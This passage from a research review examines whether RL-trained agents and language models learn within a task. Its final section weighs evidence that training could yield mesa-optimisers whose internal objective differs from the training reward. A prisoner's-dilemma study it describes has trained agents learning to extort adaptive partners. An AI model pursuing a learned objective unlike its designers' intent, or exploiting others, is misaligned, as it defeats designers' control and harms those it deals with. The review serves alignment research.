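A stronger argument for the default view is that every training run covers a finite number of environments. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that this leaves the agent uncertain about new environments, even if each environment is fully visible.

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in whatever zoo it is placed in. It sees a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure, so strictly speaking nothing is hidden. It can also look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. During training, the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so following the map earns more reward than looking through windows. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to use the windows.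 The map still shows where the otters are, but the robot's limited training has left it unable to read new maps reliably.

Let $D$ be everything that could be learned from the training environments. Many complete accounts of the world are consistent with $D$. For the zookeeper, each account is a different rule for reading maps, and all the rules agree on the training maps. Let $P(M\mid D)$ be the probability of account $M$ given $D$. Ghosh and colleagues construct a new decision problem, which they call the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because it concerns what the agent knows).

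1. At the start of each episode, draw an account $M$ from $P(M\mid D)$ and keep it fixed.
2. Let the agent act in a world that works as $M$ describes.
3. Show the agent the state of that world at each step, but never $M$ itself.

If $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ when $M$ is true, the expected reward of $\pi$ in the constructed problem is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

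This is also the expected reward of $\pi$ in new environments if the probabilities assumed before training were right. The best policy for new environments is therefore the Bayes-optimal policy of a partially observable problem. Such a policy generally uses its history, because what happens during an episode is evidence about $M$.

One of their proofs includes a case with two equally likely worlds and three actions. Staying put gives a reward of 0 in both worlds. The first of two switches gives 1 in world A and −2 in world B, and the second gives −2 in world A and 1 in world B. Without memory, the agent can't do better than stay put and get 0, since either switch averages −0.5 per step. With memory, it can try one switch, which also averages −0.5, see which world it is in, and get 1 at every later step. Its expected total over ten steps is 8.5.

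### The agent that repeats its mistake

Ghosh and colleagues studied this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to. If it is wrong, it loses 1 point and guesses again with the same picture, up to 20 guesses. They trained a standard RL agent, DQN, on 10,000 pictures and tested it on others.

When the agent's first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until time ran out. Two alternatives did better on new pictures, although all three performed equally well in training. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other crossed off each wrong label and tried the next most likely one.

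The difference can be large. Suppose each agent's first guess is right on 90% of new pictures. The agent that repeats itself loses 20 points on each picture it first gets wrong, or 2 points per picture on average. An agent that guesses randomly after its first mistake loses about 0.88 points per picture, and one that crosses off wrong labels loses 0.5, even if it tries the remaining labels in random order.

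Poor exploration can't explain the failure, because the researchers gave the agent the result of every possible guess about every training picture. But the agent had no memory, so it couldn't keep track of its wrong guesses. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a recurrent agent would have learned.

### Does training reward favour the adaptive policy?

The proof shows which policy is best in environments the agent hasn't met, but the outer algorithm maximises reward in the training environments. Once an agent labels every training picture correctly on its first guess, its behaviour after a mistake no longer affects its reward, so training doesn't favour crossing off wrong labels over repeating them. The agent that did cross them off did not learn this by RL. Ghosh and colleagues built it from a trained classifier and a rule they wrote themselves.

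A network with memory might learn the rule early in training, when it still makes mistakes and a good second guess earns reward. It might then lose the rule as the mistakes disappear, just as an agent could stop tracking payouts once it had memorised which arm was good on each machine. If there are too many training environments to memorise, the mistakes never disappear, and reward should keep favouring the adaptive policy. The argument from finite training therefore supports the default view mainly where the training set is large and varied, and much less where the network can master every training environment.

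Training an agent on reward can make it perform worse outside its training tasks. Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard agent on only 50 levels of a Procgen maze game. Its score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from.

Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalises each policy for differing from a combination of all four. With 200 training levels, it outperformed the standard agent on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. These policies have no memory either. Where they disagree, the combined policy may take any of several actions, which helps it avoid getting stuck but doesn't let it learn from the level it is in. LEEP's results are evidence that uncertainty about new environments matters, but they don't show that RL training produces agents that reduce this uncertainty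 as they act.

### Five kinds of training

Whether the conditions are normal depends on the kind of training. The table compares five common kinds.

| Training | Evidence about reward | Evidence about past actions | Memory | What varies between tasks | Adaptation observed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless network on one video game | Usually on the screen | Visible effects | At most a few recent frames | Little that the screen hides | None known, and optimal play seldom needs it |
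| Self-play in a board game | The result, at the end | Position on the board | Often unnecessary | The opponent, which resembles the agent | No direct evidence |
| Procedurally generated games | Usually on the screen | Visible effects | Optional | Levels, and sometimes hidden rules | Recurrence adds little in default Procgen games; DeepMind's AdA adapts to hidden rules |
| Robots with randomised physics | Often visible progress | Movement of the body | Recurrent network or transformer | Masses, joints and friction, which the robot can't read off directly | Yes |
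| Agents with varied co-players | Results of joint actions | Shown in the observation or its effects | Recurrent network | The partner's skill or strategy | Yes |

The entry for board games is based mostly on reasoning. In a game such as chess, the position essentially determines the best move against a perfect opponent, so an agent can play very well without tracking its opponent's past behavior. Adapting to its opponent would help only if the agent met opponents with different weaknesses.

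### Robots with unfamiliar bodies

OpenAI's robot hand adapted to changes in physics, but it was always the same kind of hand. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), of the robotics company Skild AI, varied the whole body. They generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels, that differed in their joints, proportions and masses. None copied the exact measurements of a commercial model. A single network had to make all of them move as commanded.

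The network's input included past states and actions, but not the reward or a description of the robot's body. Training followed the RL² design, with several attempts for each robot. The network was a form of transformer that passes information from one stretch of experience to the next, so it could use up to 896 steps of experience, or about 18 seconds. According to Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, most earlier walking controllers used only a few hundred milliseconds.

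They tested the network in simulation on ten real robot designs not used in training. A score of 1 means the robot covered the full distance to its goal. TRON1 is a two-legged robot without ankles, which makes it hard to balance.

| Agent | Average over ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, without practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
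| Transformer told the body's geometry, with a 64-step memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Transformer trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The average gain from practice is small because the agent did almost all its adapting in the first seconds of the test. The benefit of memory across attempts is clearer with TRON1, which can fall before the agent has learned to balance it. In one simulated example, TRON1 fell in the early attempts and was walking by the fourth.

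The recurrent network trained on the same robots and had the same chance to adapt, but it did badly on most of the test robots, so meeting the conditions was not enough. It is unclear from its scores whether it failed to infer what body it had or never learned to control such varied bodies at all.

The real robots also coped with some changes that training had not included. No robot in training had three legs, but when the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking on the other three legs within two to three seconds. A robot balancing on two legs with no ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. These are demonstrations, and the researchers don't report how often such recoveries fail.

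LocoFormer is good evidence that RL can produce adaptation without a reward input when bodies vary widely and memory is long. It is weaker evidence that this happens by default, because Liu, Pathak and Agarwal chose to keep the memory after each fall and to optimise reward over the whole series of attempts. Training LocoFormer also took 500 times as much compute as training a controller for one robot.

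### Partners who differ

An agent that works with others faces a hidden task variable whenever its partners differ in ways that it can't see. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup in a shared kitchen. The partner's speed at each of the two jobs varied between episodes, and the agent could decide which job the partner did. The agent was an ordinary recurrent network trained on the joint reward with a standard RL algorithm. It had no special component for modelling partners, and it received only its observations of the kitchen as input.

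The researchers tested the network with partners whose combinations of speeds it had not seen in training. Across five kitchens, it earned more reward on average than a network without memory and more than a recurrent network trained with a single partner. It also tended to give partners the job they were faster at. At the start of an episode, the researchers could predict the partner's speeds from the network's activations no better than chance, but their predictions became more accurate as the two worked together.

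They also trained a version that met the same variety of partners but could not choose their jobs. Its activations contained much less information about the partners' speeds. This fits the test from earlier in the report, because knowing a partner's speed is less useful to an agent that can't act on it. Some information remained, so finding it in the activations doesn't by itself prove that the agent uses it.

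This experiment is closer to ordinary training than LocoFormer is. The researchers didn't give the agent its reward as an input or join several attempts together. The adaptation came from memory, varied partners and a decision that depended on the partner. However, the researchers had added that decision to make knowledge of the partner useful.

In a competitive setting, an agent's partner can also exploit its ability to adapt. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google on 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1.

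The best way to play depends on the partner. Against a partner who always cooperates, an agent earns 200 points by always defecting and 100 by always cooperating. Against a partner who cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move, the agent earns 2 points by always defecting and still earns 100 by always cooperating.

The learning agents were recurrent networks that played half their games against another learning agent and half against fixed players. Each fixed player had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told whom they faced, but they could see both players' last moves, which together determine the reward.

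Weis and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard RL algorithm, and with their own method, in which a network learns to predict the course of the game and improves its choices by simulating what might follow. With either method, agents trained against the fixed players learned to adapt within a single game, moving towards the best response to their partner.

The researchers then froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, using its adaptation to draw it into cooperating on unequal terms. The extorting agent trained with A2C averaged a reward of about 1.25, more than the 1 per round that two cooperators get. When two extorting agents trained against each other, their attempts to steer each other pushed both towards cooperation, though some A2C runs later collapsed into defection. In the full experiment, which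 mixed fixed players and learning agents from the start, agents trained with either method ended up cooperating.

Two changes to the training removed this result. In the first, the agents were told at the start of each game what kind of partner they faced. The partners were as varied as before, but the learning agents ended up defecting against each other. In the second, the agents trained only against another learning agent, and they also ended up defecting. For the researchers' own method, this second change also altered the data used to prepare the network, so the A2C version is the better comparison.

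Training against another learner is the closest of these experiments to self-play. The opponent changes during training, but slowly, so the agent faces only about one strategy at a time, and the outer algorithm can keep up by adjusting the weights. The prisoner's dilemma differs from board games, though, so the result may not carry over to them, and agents that always defect against each other might still adapt to a new opponent. A self-play system that also trains against many of its earlier versions would restore some of the variety in opponents.

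## Do language models trained by RL meet the conditions?

A language model starts RL training with a long memory, its context, and it usually trains on a far wider range of tasks than the agents in the previous section. Whether it has anything to learn within a task depends on what it observes after it acts, which differs between two common kinds of training.

In single-answer training, the model receives a problem, such as an equation to solve or a program to write, and produces reasoning followed by one answer. A checker scores the answer, and the outer algorithm uses the score to adjust the weights, but the score never enters the model's context. In multi-step training, the model acts through tools. It opens a file, runs a test or loads a web page, and the result enters its context before it chooses its next action.

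Suppose a request for a program has two possible readings and the checker accepts only one. Each reading is right for half of the tasks, and the wording doesn't show which one applies. If the model can only submit a single answer without testing it, its expected score is 0.5 whichever reading it picks. If it can run one reliable test before it submits, it can try one reading, switch if the test fails, and always score 1. Training then rewards the model for reacting to test results.

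| Ingredient | Single-answer training | Multi-step training with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Observations correlated with reward | Only the model's own checks of its work | Test results, error messages, page contents |
| Observations correlated with past actions | The text it has written so far | Its earlier commands and their effects |
| Persistent memory | The context, until the answer ends | The context, until the attempt ends or the context fills up |
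| Distribution of tasks | Many problems, mostly stated in full | Many problems, often with bugs, files or facts that the model has to find |

The model's own checks can support a kind of trial and error. To solve $x^2-5x+6=0$, it can try $x=1$ and get 2, then try $x=2$ and get 0. Getting 0 correlates with reward, and the context shows which trial produced it. But the equation already determines its solutions, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from these trials. The trials help the model because it can't work out everything the problem implies at once. Single-answer training can therefore favour trying, checking and starting again, but it gives the model no practice in using outside feedback.

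Training programs often sample several answers to the same problem, but the model writes each answer without seeing the others, so it cannot learn from one attempt before making the next. The outer algorithm compares the answers' scores and adjusts the weights.

Multi-step training comes much closer to the RL² set-up. When a test fails, a coding agent learns something about the bug that it couldn't see in the request, and the best next action depends on the result. The test is useful as long as its results agree with the final checker's. But if every attempt starts with an empty context, the agent has no reason to use one attempt to learn something for the next.

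### What the model could do before RL

An agent that adapts after multi-step RL training may have learned to do so earlier, from predicting text. GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, could already use examples in its context in 2020. Written text also contains many records of trial and error, such as a forum thread in which someone tries a repair, reports the resulting error and tries a different repair.

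Xie and colleagues distinguish networks trained to imitate records of a known RL algorithm at work from networks trained only to earn or predict reward. It is not very surprising when the first kind behaves like an RL algorithm, since it was trained to copy one, but it is more surprising when the second kind does. A language model has had a good deal of imitation training before RL begins, although its records come from people rather than from an RL algorithm.

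To help separate the effects, researchers can test the same model before and after RL, or train two copies, one with separate attempts and one with linked attempts at the same task. The success rate alone isn't enough in either comparison, because RL can raise it by making the model better at its first attempt. The change in success from one attempt to the next, or performance on a task that can only be solved by gathering evidence, is more informative.

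### The same model before and after training

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, before and after training on text games. The ten kinds of game included twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, a murder mystery and a bandit. In each game, the model has to discover hidden information over several turns. The game's replies enter the model's context, but the final score doesn't.

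The researchers generally had the model play each training game 20 times. They trained it to imitate successful plays, then to prefer the best play of a game to a worse one. Strictly speaking, this is preference training on stored games, not online RL, in which the model keeps playing as it improves. The researchers chose it because it needs less computing power, but they expect online RL to work better.

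Training on all ten kinds of game raised the average success rate by 47% of its original value. The bandit result is better evidence of adaptation because the model trained only on the other nine kinds of game, so it could not have learned a bandit strategy from bandit examples. It had 20 pulls to find the arm with the highest average payout, and training raised its success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%. Tajwar and colleagues repeated this test with other games left out of training. Success improved on those they report, though only slightly on Mastermind, where the player has to deduce a secret code.

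Some of the improvement may not come from adaptation. In games run by a program, including the bandit, the researchers counted an answer in the wrong format as a failure. Training on other games could teach the model to follow the format without teaching it to explore. But the trained model needed fewer turns on average to solve its tasks, which better formatting doesn't easily explain. The bandit result also comes from a single test task.

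The method can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows some of the time, and Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that it would work less well without a good starting model. Their results therefore suggest that reward-based selection can make a model gather evidence more reliably if it already does so occasionally. They don't show that it could create this behaviour in a network without pretraining, which the 2016 bandit experiments did show.

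Before their experiments on exploration, Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, used an RL algorithm to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on Frozen Lake, the grid game with hidden holes. They did not test the original model. The training records came from a conventional RL agent on 250 versions of the game. The researchers shuffled the episodes for each map so that the model could not simply imitate an improving agent. The context held 20 to 40 episodes on one map before the map changed, and it included the reward whenever the agent reached the goal.

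On 50 new maps, the agent at first reached the goal about 10% of the time, and its score later rose by about 900%. This increase overstates how much the agent learned from its context, because the low starting score came largely from random play. Over the first 20 episodes, the researchers reduced the share of the agent's moves that they replaced with random ones from all to none. The score could have risen when the random moves stopped even if the agent had learned nothing about the map.

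Another of their tests provides better evidence. After 30 episodes, when the period of random moves was over, they changed the map without telling the agent. Its score dropped and then recovered almost to its earlier level, although its weights were fixed. The agent also improved on maps larger than any in training, though by much less.

The agent performed poorly without the random moves. With them, it rarely fell into holes, but it often walked around the same loop until it ran out of steps. Most of its failures came from not exploring the whole map. Its training gave no credit for exploration that helped only in a later episode, and Rentschler and Roberts suggested adding this credit as a possible remedy.

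### Linking several attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LaMer, a method for training language agents that gives the agent up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The task then restarts from the same position, with the reflection and the record of the failed attempt still in the agent's context.

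An action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ receives the credit

$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m>n}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the attempt, and $g_0^{(m)}$ is the discounted reward from the whole of a later attempt $m$. Ordinary RL keeps only the first term. Jiang and colleagues set $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ to 0.6, so a move in the first attempt gets 60% of the credit for reward in the second and 36% for reward in the third. Training also adjusts how the agent writes its reflections, using the reward from the attempts that follow.

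They compared LaMer with ordinary RL on the same model, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Both versions used the same RL algorithm and 24 attempts per task in each training update. The attempts were separate in ordinary RL and grouped into eight series of three in LaMer. The researchers also tested the original model, prompting it to reflect on its failures.

The tasks were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; MineSweeper, where the player must uncover every safe square; and Webshop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three attempts.

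| Agent | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with reflection | 6.4 → 12.1 | 5.5 → 9.8 | 2.7 → 3.5 |
| Ordinary RL | 41.6 → 44.1 | 52.0 → 55.1 | 73.4 → 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 → 55.9 | 44.1 → 74.4 | 67.8 → 89.1 |

Ordinary RL made the model much better at its first attempt, but two more attempts added only two or three points. With LaMer, they added 13 to 30 points. Of the MineSweeper boards that each agent failed at first, LaMer solved 40% on the second attempt and ordinary RL solved only 6%. Pretraining alone can't explain this difference, because both agents began as the same model. The original model didn't gain much from its reflections. On Sokoban, it solved 12.1% of puzzles within three attempts with reflection and 12.9% with a plain prompt.

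LaMer did worse than ordinary RL on the first attempt at MineSweeper and Webshop. It may have given up some early success to gain information, as a good explorer should. Another possible reason is that it had less practice at succeeding without a record of earlier failures, because it made at most eight first attempts at each task per update, compared with 24 under ordinary RL.

Some of LaMer's successes on later attempts may also come from trying something different, which can help even if the agent learns nothing from its failures. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary RL made the model's sequences of moves less varied, while LaMer kept more of the original model's variety. An agent that repeats its first answer, like the DQN agent that guessed the same clothing label 20 times, gains little from more attempts.

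Changing what the agent remembers gives some evidence about this. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of the agent that kept only the record of earlier attempts, only the reflections, or both. These are the success rates within three attempts.

| What stays in the context | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of attempts | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
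| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

On Sokoban, the version that kept only the record did worse than ordinary RL, which solved 44.1%, even though it had several linked attempts, credit for later success and a full account of what had happened. In LaMer, a short reflection worked better than the full history from which the agent wrote it, so the form of the memory matters as well as its contents. Ritter and colleagues also found that form mattered, because their network could not learn to use a stored memory fed in as extra inputs. But none of LaMer's three versions started a new attempt without memory, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain depends on memory.

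Sokoban also differs from the other tasks because the agent can see the whole board and the prompt states the rules, so a failed attempt reveals no hidden information about the puzzle. It can still help an agent that plans badly by showing that one sequence of pushes leaves a box stuck in a corner. LaMer gained more from extra attempts in MineSweeper, where the mines are hidden, than in Sokoban.

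LaMer's advantage over ordinary RL carried over to some unfamiliar tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the researchers trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. On chores that involved cooling an object, the original model succeeded 42.8% of the time, ordinary RL 58.1% and LaMer 81.0%. On chores with two objects to put away, the figures were 21.2%, 36.0% and 50.2%. LaMer also led ordinary RL by 22 points on cleaning, one of the training chores, so the results don't suggest that its advantage was especially large on new chores.

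LaMer took about twice as long to train as ordinary RL because the agent must finish one attempt before starting the next, whereas separate attempts can run in parallel. This gives developers a practical reason to keep attempts separate. Multi-step RL may meet the conditions within an attempt by default, but learning from one attempt to the next seems to require developers to train for it deliberately, at least for a model of this size.

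### Putting the score in the context

In single-answer training, the model's context doesn't include the score, but someone using the trained model can add it. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Is Enough*, without further training. After each answer, they added the answer and its score to the prompt and asked the model to try again. In some prompts they asked for an answer completely different from the earlier ones, and in others they asked for one that would score higher.

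One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played, and the same model with a different prompt scored each step by how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. In one example, the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model adds 9 and 10 to get 19, subtracts 13 to get 6, and adds 4 to get 10. The three steps score 3, 3 and 0. On the next attempt, the model could keep the first two steps and multiply 6 by 4 to make 24.

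When the prompts alternated between exploring and improving, the model solved 90% of 100 problems at least once within 50 attempts. It solved 49% when it drew 50 separate answers, even though the researchers used the true result to pick the best one. It solved 47% when asked to criticise and revise its own answers.

A model that tries more varied answers would also solve more problems at least once, even if it ignored the scores. Song and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts. Performance dropped when they set every score to zero, when they removed the scores and asked only for different answers, and when they kept only the last three attempts. The drop without scores shows that variety alone doesn't explain the result. The drop with zeros is harder to interpret, because a zero both withholds information and marks a good step as worthless.

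In the Game of 24, the scores come from the model itself, so they add no outside information. They may help in the same way as the extra value estimates in *RL3*, by putting information the model could have worked out itself into a form that is easier to use. In another experiment, which did supply outside information, Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 scientific papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write their abstracts. The score measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the model's version. With scores in the context, the model kept improving over 200 attempts, while separate answers and written self-criticism soon stopped helping. The model could not have remembered these abstracts, so this is better evidence that it learned from the scores. Still, a model can raise this kind of score by covering more possible wording,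 without working out what the paper found.

Scores in the context did not always beat other kinds of feedback. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the open model Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode solved 66.6% without feedback, 80.0% with scores and 83.3% when it criticised its own answers. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the best result with scores was an average of 88 out of 100, compared with 83 for self-criticism.

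These experiments show that a model can use reward in its context without being trained for this procedure. They can't show where the ability came from, because Song and colleagues did not compare the models with earlier versions that had only learned to predict text. But they do make the confound harder to dismiss, because a developer who adds scores to the context during RL may be training an ability the model already has.

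### Unfamiliar games

The training studies used models with four or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests leading models on this kind of learning with unfamiliar interactive games. To score well, a model has to figure out how each game works by playing it. People can solve all of the games.

Leading models scored very low when the benchmark came out in 2026. A large improvement would not by itself show that RL had taught a model to learn within a task, because part of the gain could come from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The harness can determine how much of the earlier play stays in the context.

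In a long game, an agent may find out what a button does and need that fact hundreds of steps later. If the fact is no longer in its context, or the agent fails to pick it out from thousands of other observations, the agent has to discover it again. Better context management could prevent this without changing the weights.

However, comparing a model's scores on two harnesses would not isolate the effect of memory, because context management can not only keep more of the past but also shorten it, reorganise it or remove distractions. In LaMer, for example, a reflection alone worked better than a reflection with the full record. A controlled test would use the same harness and vary only how much of the earlier play the model could see.

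Comparing successive models would not isolate the effect of RL either, because they can also differ in pretraining and size. To measure how much RL contributes, one would have to run the same model on the same harness before and after RL training, first with separate attempts and then with linked ones.

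## What follows for alignment?

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. An agent that learns within a task makes this harder, because its designers choose the reward that the outer algorithm maximises but not the inner algorithm's criterion for success. In the best-known statement of this worry, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that training may produce a network that is itself an optimiser, and that its objective may differ from the training reward.

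### What counts as an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser narrowly, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system meets this definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. They call a trained network that searches in this way a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses its mesa-objective.

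An agent that stays after a win and switches after a loss is not a mesa-optimiser, although no policy earns more over two pulls on the two-armed machine. Even so, Hubinger and colleagues say the 2016 experiments by Wang, Duan and their colleagues came closest, among existing research, to producing one. They are cautious, writing that the researchers "claim" their networks run learning procedures of their own. They report that Wang and colleagues also argue from behaviour, reasoning that the network must contain a learning procedure because it handles very varied problems without retraining. But a learning procedure can be as simple as a running count, so this argument does not show that the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser.

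They also give a theoretical reason why varied tasks might produce optimisers. Suppose an environment has $N$ instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. The outer algorithm has a budget of $P$ bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of candidates. It can spend part of this budget, $f(x)$, on building a network that does $x$ bits of optimisation for itself in whichever instance it meets, and divide the rest among the instances. Each instance then gets a total of

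$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose $P=10{,}000$ and, for illustration, $f(x)=x^2$. With 10 instances, the best choice is $x=5$, which raises the total from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 100 instances, the best choice is $x=50$, which raises the total from 100 bits to 125. With 200 or more instances, the whole budget should go into the inner optimiser.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. One that matters a good deal for RL² is that the model counts bits regardless of how the network supplies them. A running count, for example, also narrows two possible habits to one on each new machine. So the model gives reason to expect some kind of adaptation on a varied task distribution, but weaker reason to expect search.

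They suggest that search could arise even from training on a single maze, if training favours short programs strongly enough, since a general path-finding procedure takes less space to describe than a long list of turns. However, when Wijmans and colleagues trained their blind agent in a single house, it memorised the paths instead.

### Did the DeepMind agents show learned optimisation?

Adam Scholl wrote up Botvinick's interview in 2020 for other AI safety researchers, and took the DeepMind results as tentative evidence that learned optimisation arises in practice. Nevan Wichers objected that the policy might be very simple. Nine times out of ten it could choose the picture that had brought the most reward in the last ten steps, and otherwise choose at random. Such a policy would never consider possible actions and score them.

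Branwen replied that researchers usually think these networks do more than that, and track the sufficient statistics of the Bayes-optimal solution. Mikulik and colleagues' comparison of trained and ideal agents supports this view on several bandit tasks. But Wichers's point still stands, because a network can update a statistic and use it to choose an action without searching.

Shah, who thought adaptation was to be expected anyway, considered the experiments close to zero evidence that the weights encode a search algorithm.

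Scholl pointed out in reply that OpenAI's RL² paper also describes its network as able to learn in its hidden activations. That is a fair defence of the word "learning", but it doesn't support claims about search, since neither group had shown that its network searched.

Hubinger agreed with Shah on this, although his own paper lists the experiments. He said the results weren't new and weren't evidence about the internal structure of models, so they weren't really evidence of mesa-optimisation. This is compatible with listing them, because the experiments could have been the closest existing research to mesa-optimisation and still have been far from demonstrating it.

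Demski first called the results significant evidence that learned optimisation is common in existing systems, and suggestive evidence that inner alignment problems, in which a network's own objective differs from its training reward, would soon be common. After the discussion, he wrote that the results were only a small amount of evidence.

Yet he became more worried about inner alignment. He had thought of the problem as a rare event that is hard to foresee. Now he saw a gradual spectrum, as in his weather example, from a good model of one's surroundings to a general learning procedure, and no reason for larger systems to stop partway along it.

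Demski also thought an agent could be a concern without searching. He was fairly relaxed about networks that follow a simple rule, as a thermostat does, because they don't plan with a model of the world. An inner RL algorithm seemed worse to him because it could adapt to new situations and behave in novel ways, and because it might be model-based. The evidence that it is model-based is thin, since it comes largely from the two-step task, which doesn't rule out a model-free system.

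### From adapting to planning

In his post for Conjecture, Sharkey attributes the danger to agents that search or plan, rather than to adapting agents as such, and argues that larger adapting agents will probably learn to do so. He offers three indications, which he calls weak. Some agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban behave as if they plan. The human prefrontal cortex, which may run an inner RL algorithm, is also heavily involved in planning. The third indication, which he finds the most convincing, is that the mathematics of acting under uncertainty has a structure that resembles planning.

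The mathematical argument starts from Ortega and colleagues' formula, which averages the actions of experts over the hidden task variable. A network can't consider every possible world, so Sharkey suggests that it might learn to:

1. pick out a few of the worlds that its experience makes most likely;
2. work out the best action in each, probably by predicting what different actions would lead to;
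3. choose the action that works best across those worlds, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

He concedes that a network might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole average at once. Such heuristics are clearly enough for the two-armed machine, because a network that follows the running count never has to represent a world in which the left arm is good and simulate pulling it.

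Harder tasks could make his procedure more attractive. Suppose each of ten corridors in a maze may be open or blocked, giving 1,024 possible mazes. If the blockages are independent, ten probabilities can fully describe the agent's beliefs about them. But the best turn depends on how the blockages combine, and there may be no simple rule for computing it from those probabilities. Imagining a few likely mazes and finding a route through each would be a sensible method. Still, a network may find another shortcut, as Fang and Rajan's transformer did in its unfamiliar mazes.

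A more basic difficulty is that the formula describes a network that imitates experts, not one trained on reward. On the eleven-lever machine, an expert who knows which lever pays 5 pulls it straight away. No expert in any possible world pulls the informative lever, so an average over experts gives it a probability of zero, yet Wang and colleagues' agent, which was trained on reward, pulled it first.

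The eleventh lever is worth pulling because of what the agent will know afterwards, so seeing its value requires looking ahead. In this respect, a reward-trained agent's objective looks more like planning than the formula Sharkey cites does. But the outer algorithm can find that value during training and leave the network with a fixed rule of pulling the eleventh lever and then the lever it points to. So we can't tell from the objective alone whether the looking ahead happens in the network or in the training process.

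### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) trained an agent that had no explicit model for simulating the game. It still outperformed more specialised architectures and did well on new levels after training on a small set.

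The agent also solved considerably more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. A network without memory would gain nothing from the pause, because it would compute the same response at every step. Guez and colleagues concluded that a model-free agent can learn to show many of the behavioural characteristics of planning.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examined the effect of extra time in a network of the same kind. Six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16. The extra steps helped more on levels with long solutions, and they reduced early mistakes on levels where placing the first box carelessly can block the rest. The paper concludes, with moderate confidence, that the extra time lets the network develop its plan far enough to avoid making the level unsolvable.

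However, the amount of thinking did not correlate with how much work A\*, a standard search algorithm, needs to solve a level. If the network searches, it probably does so differently.

These results are all behavioural, and Sharkey had asked for someone to look inside such agents. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for an agent with the same architecture. It uses small classifiers, called probes, to test whether the agent's activations contain concepts relevant to planning, and then alters the activations to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The paper gives examples of internal plans and examines whether the internal representations emerge in training together with planning-like behaviour. It also applies its methods to a different kind of network and to a different game, Mini Pacman.

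The interventions matter because a probe can find information that the network never uses. If changing an internal plan changes what the agent does, the plan helps determine its actions. That is much better evidence of learned planning than an improvement in performance from extra time. But it would not show that the network compares several plans against an explicit objective, which the definition of a mesa-optimiser requires.

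But Sokoban is a poor test of the step from adapting to planning. The player sees the whole board and the rules never change, so there is no hidden task variable to infer or average over. The agent uses its memory to continue a computation rather than to gather evidence about its task. Hubinger and colleagues had listed this use of memory as a reason to expect mesa-optimisers, since a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a complicated procedure.

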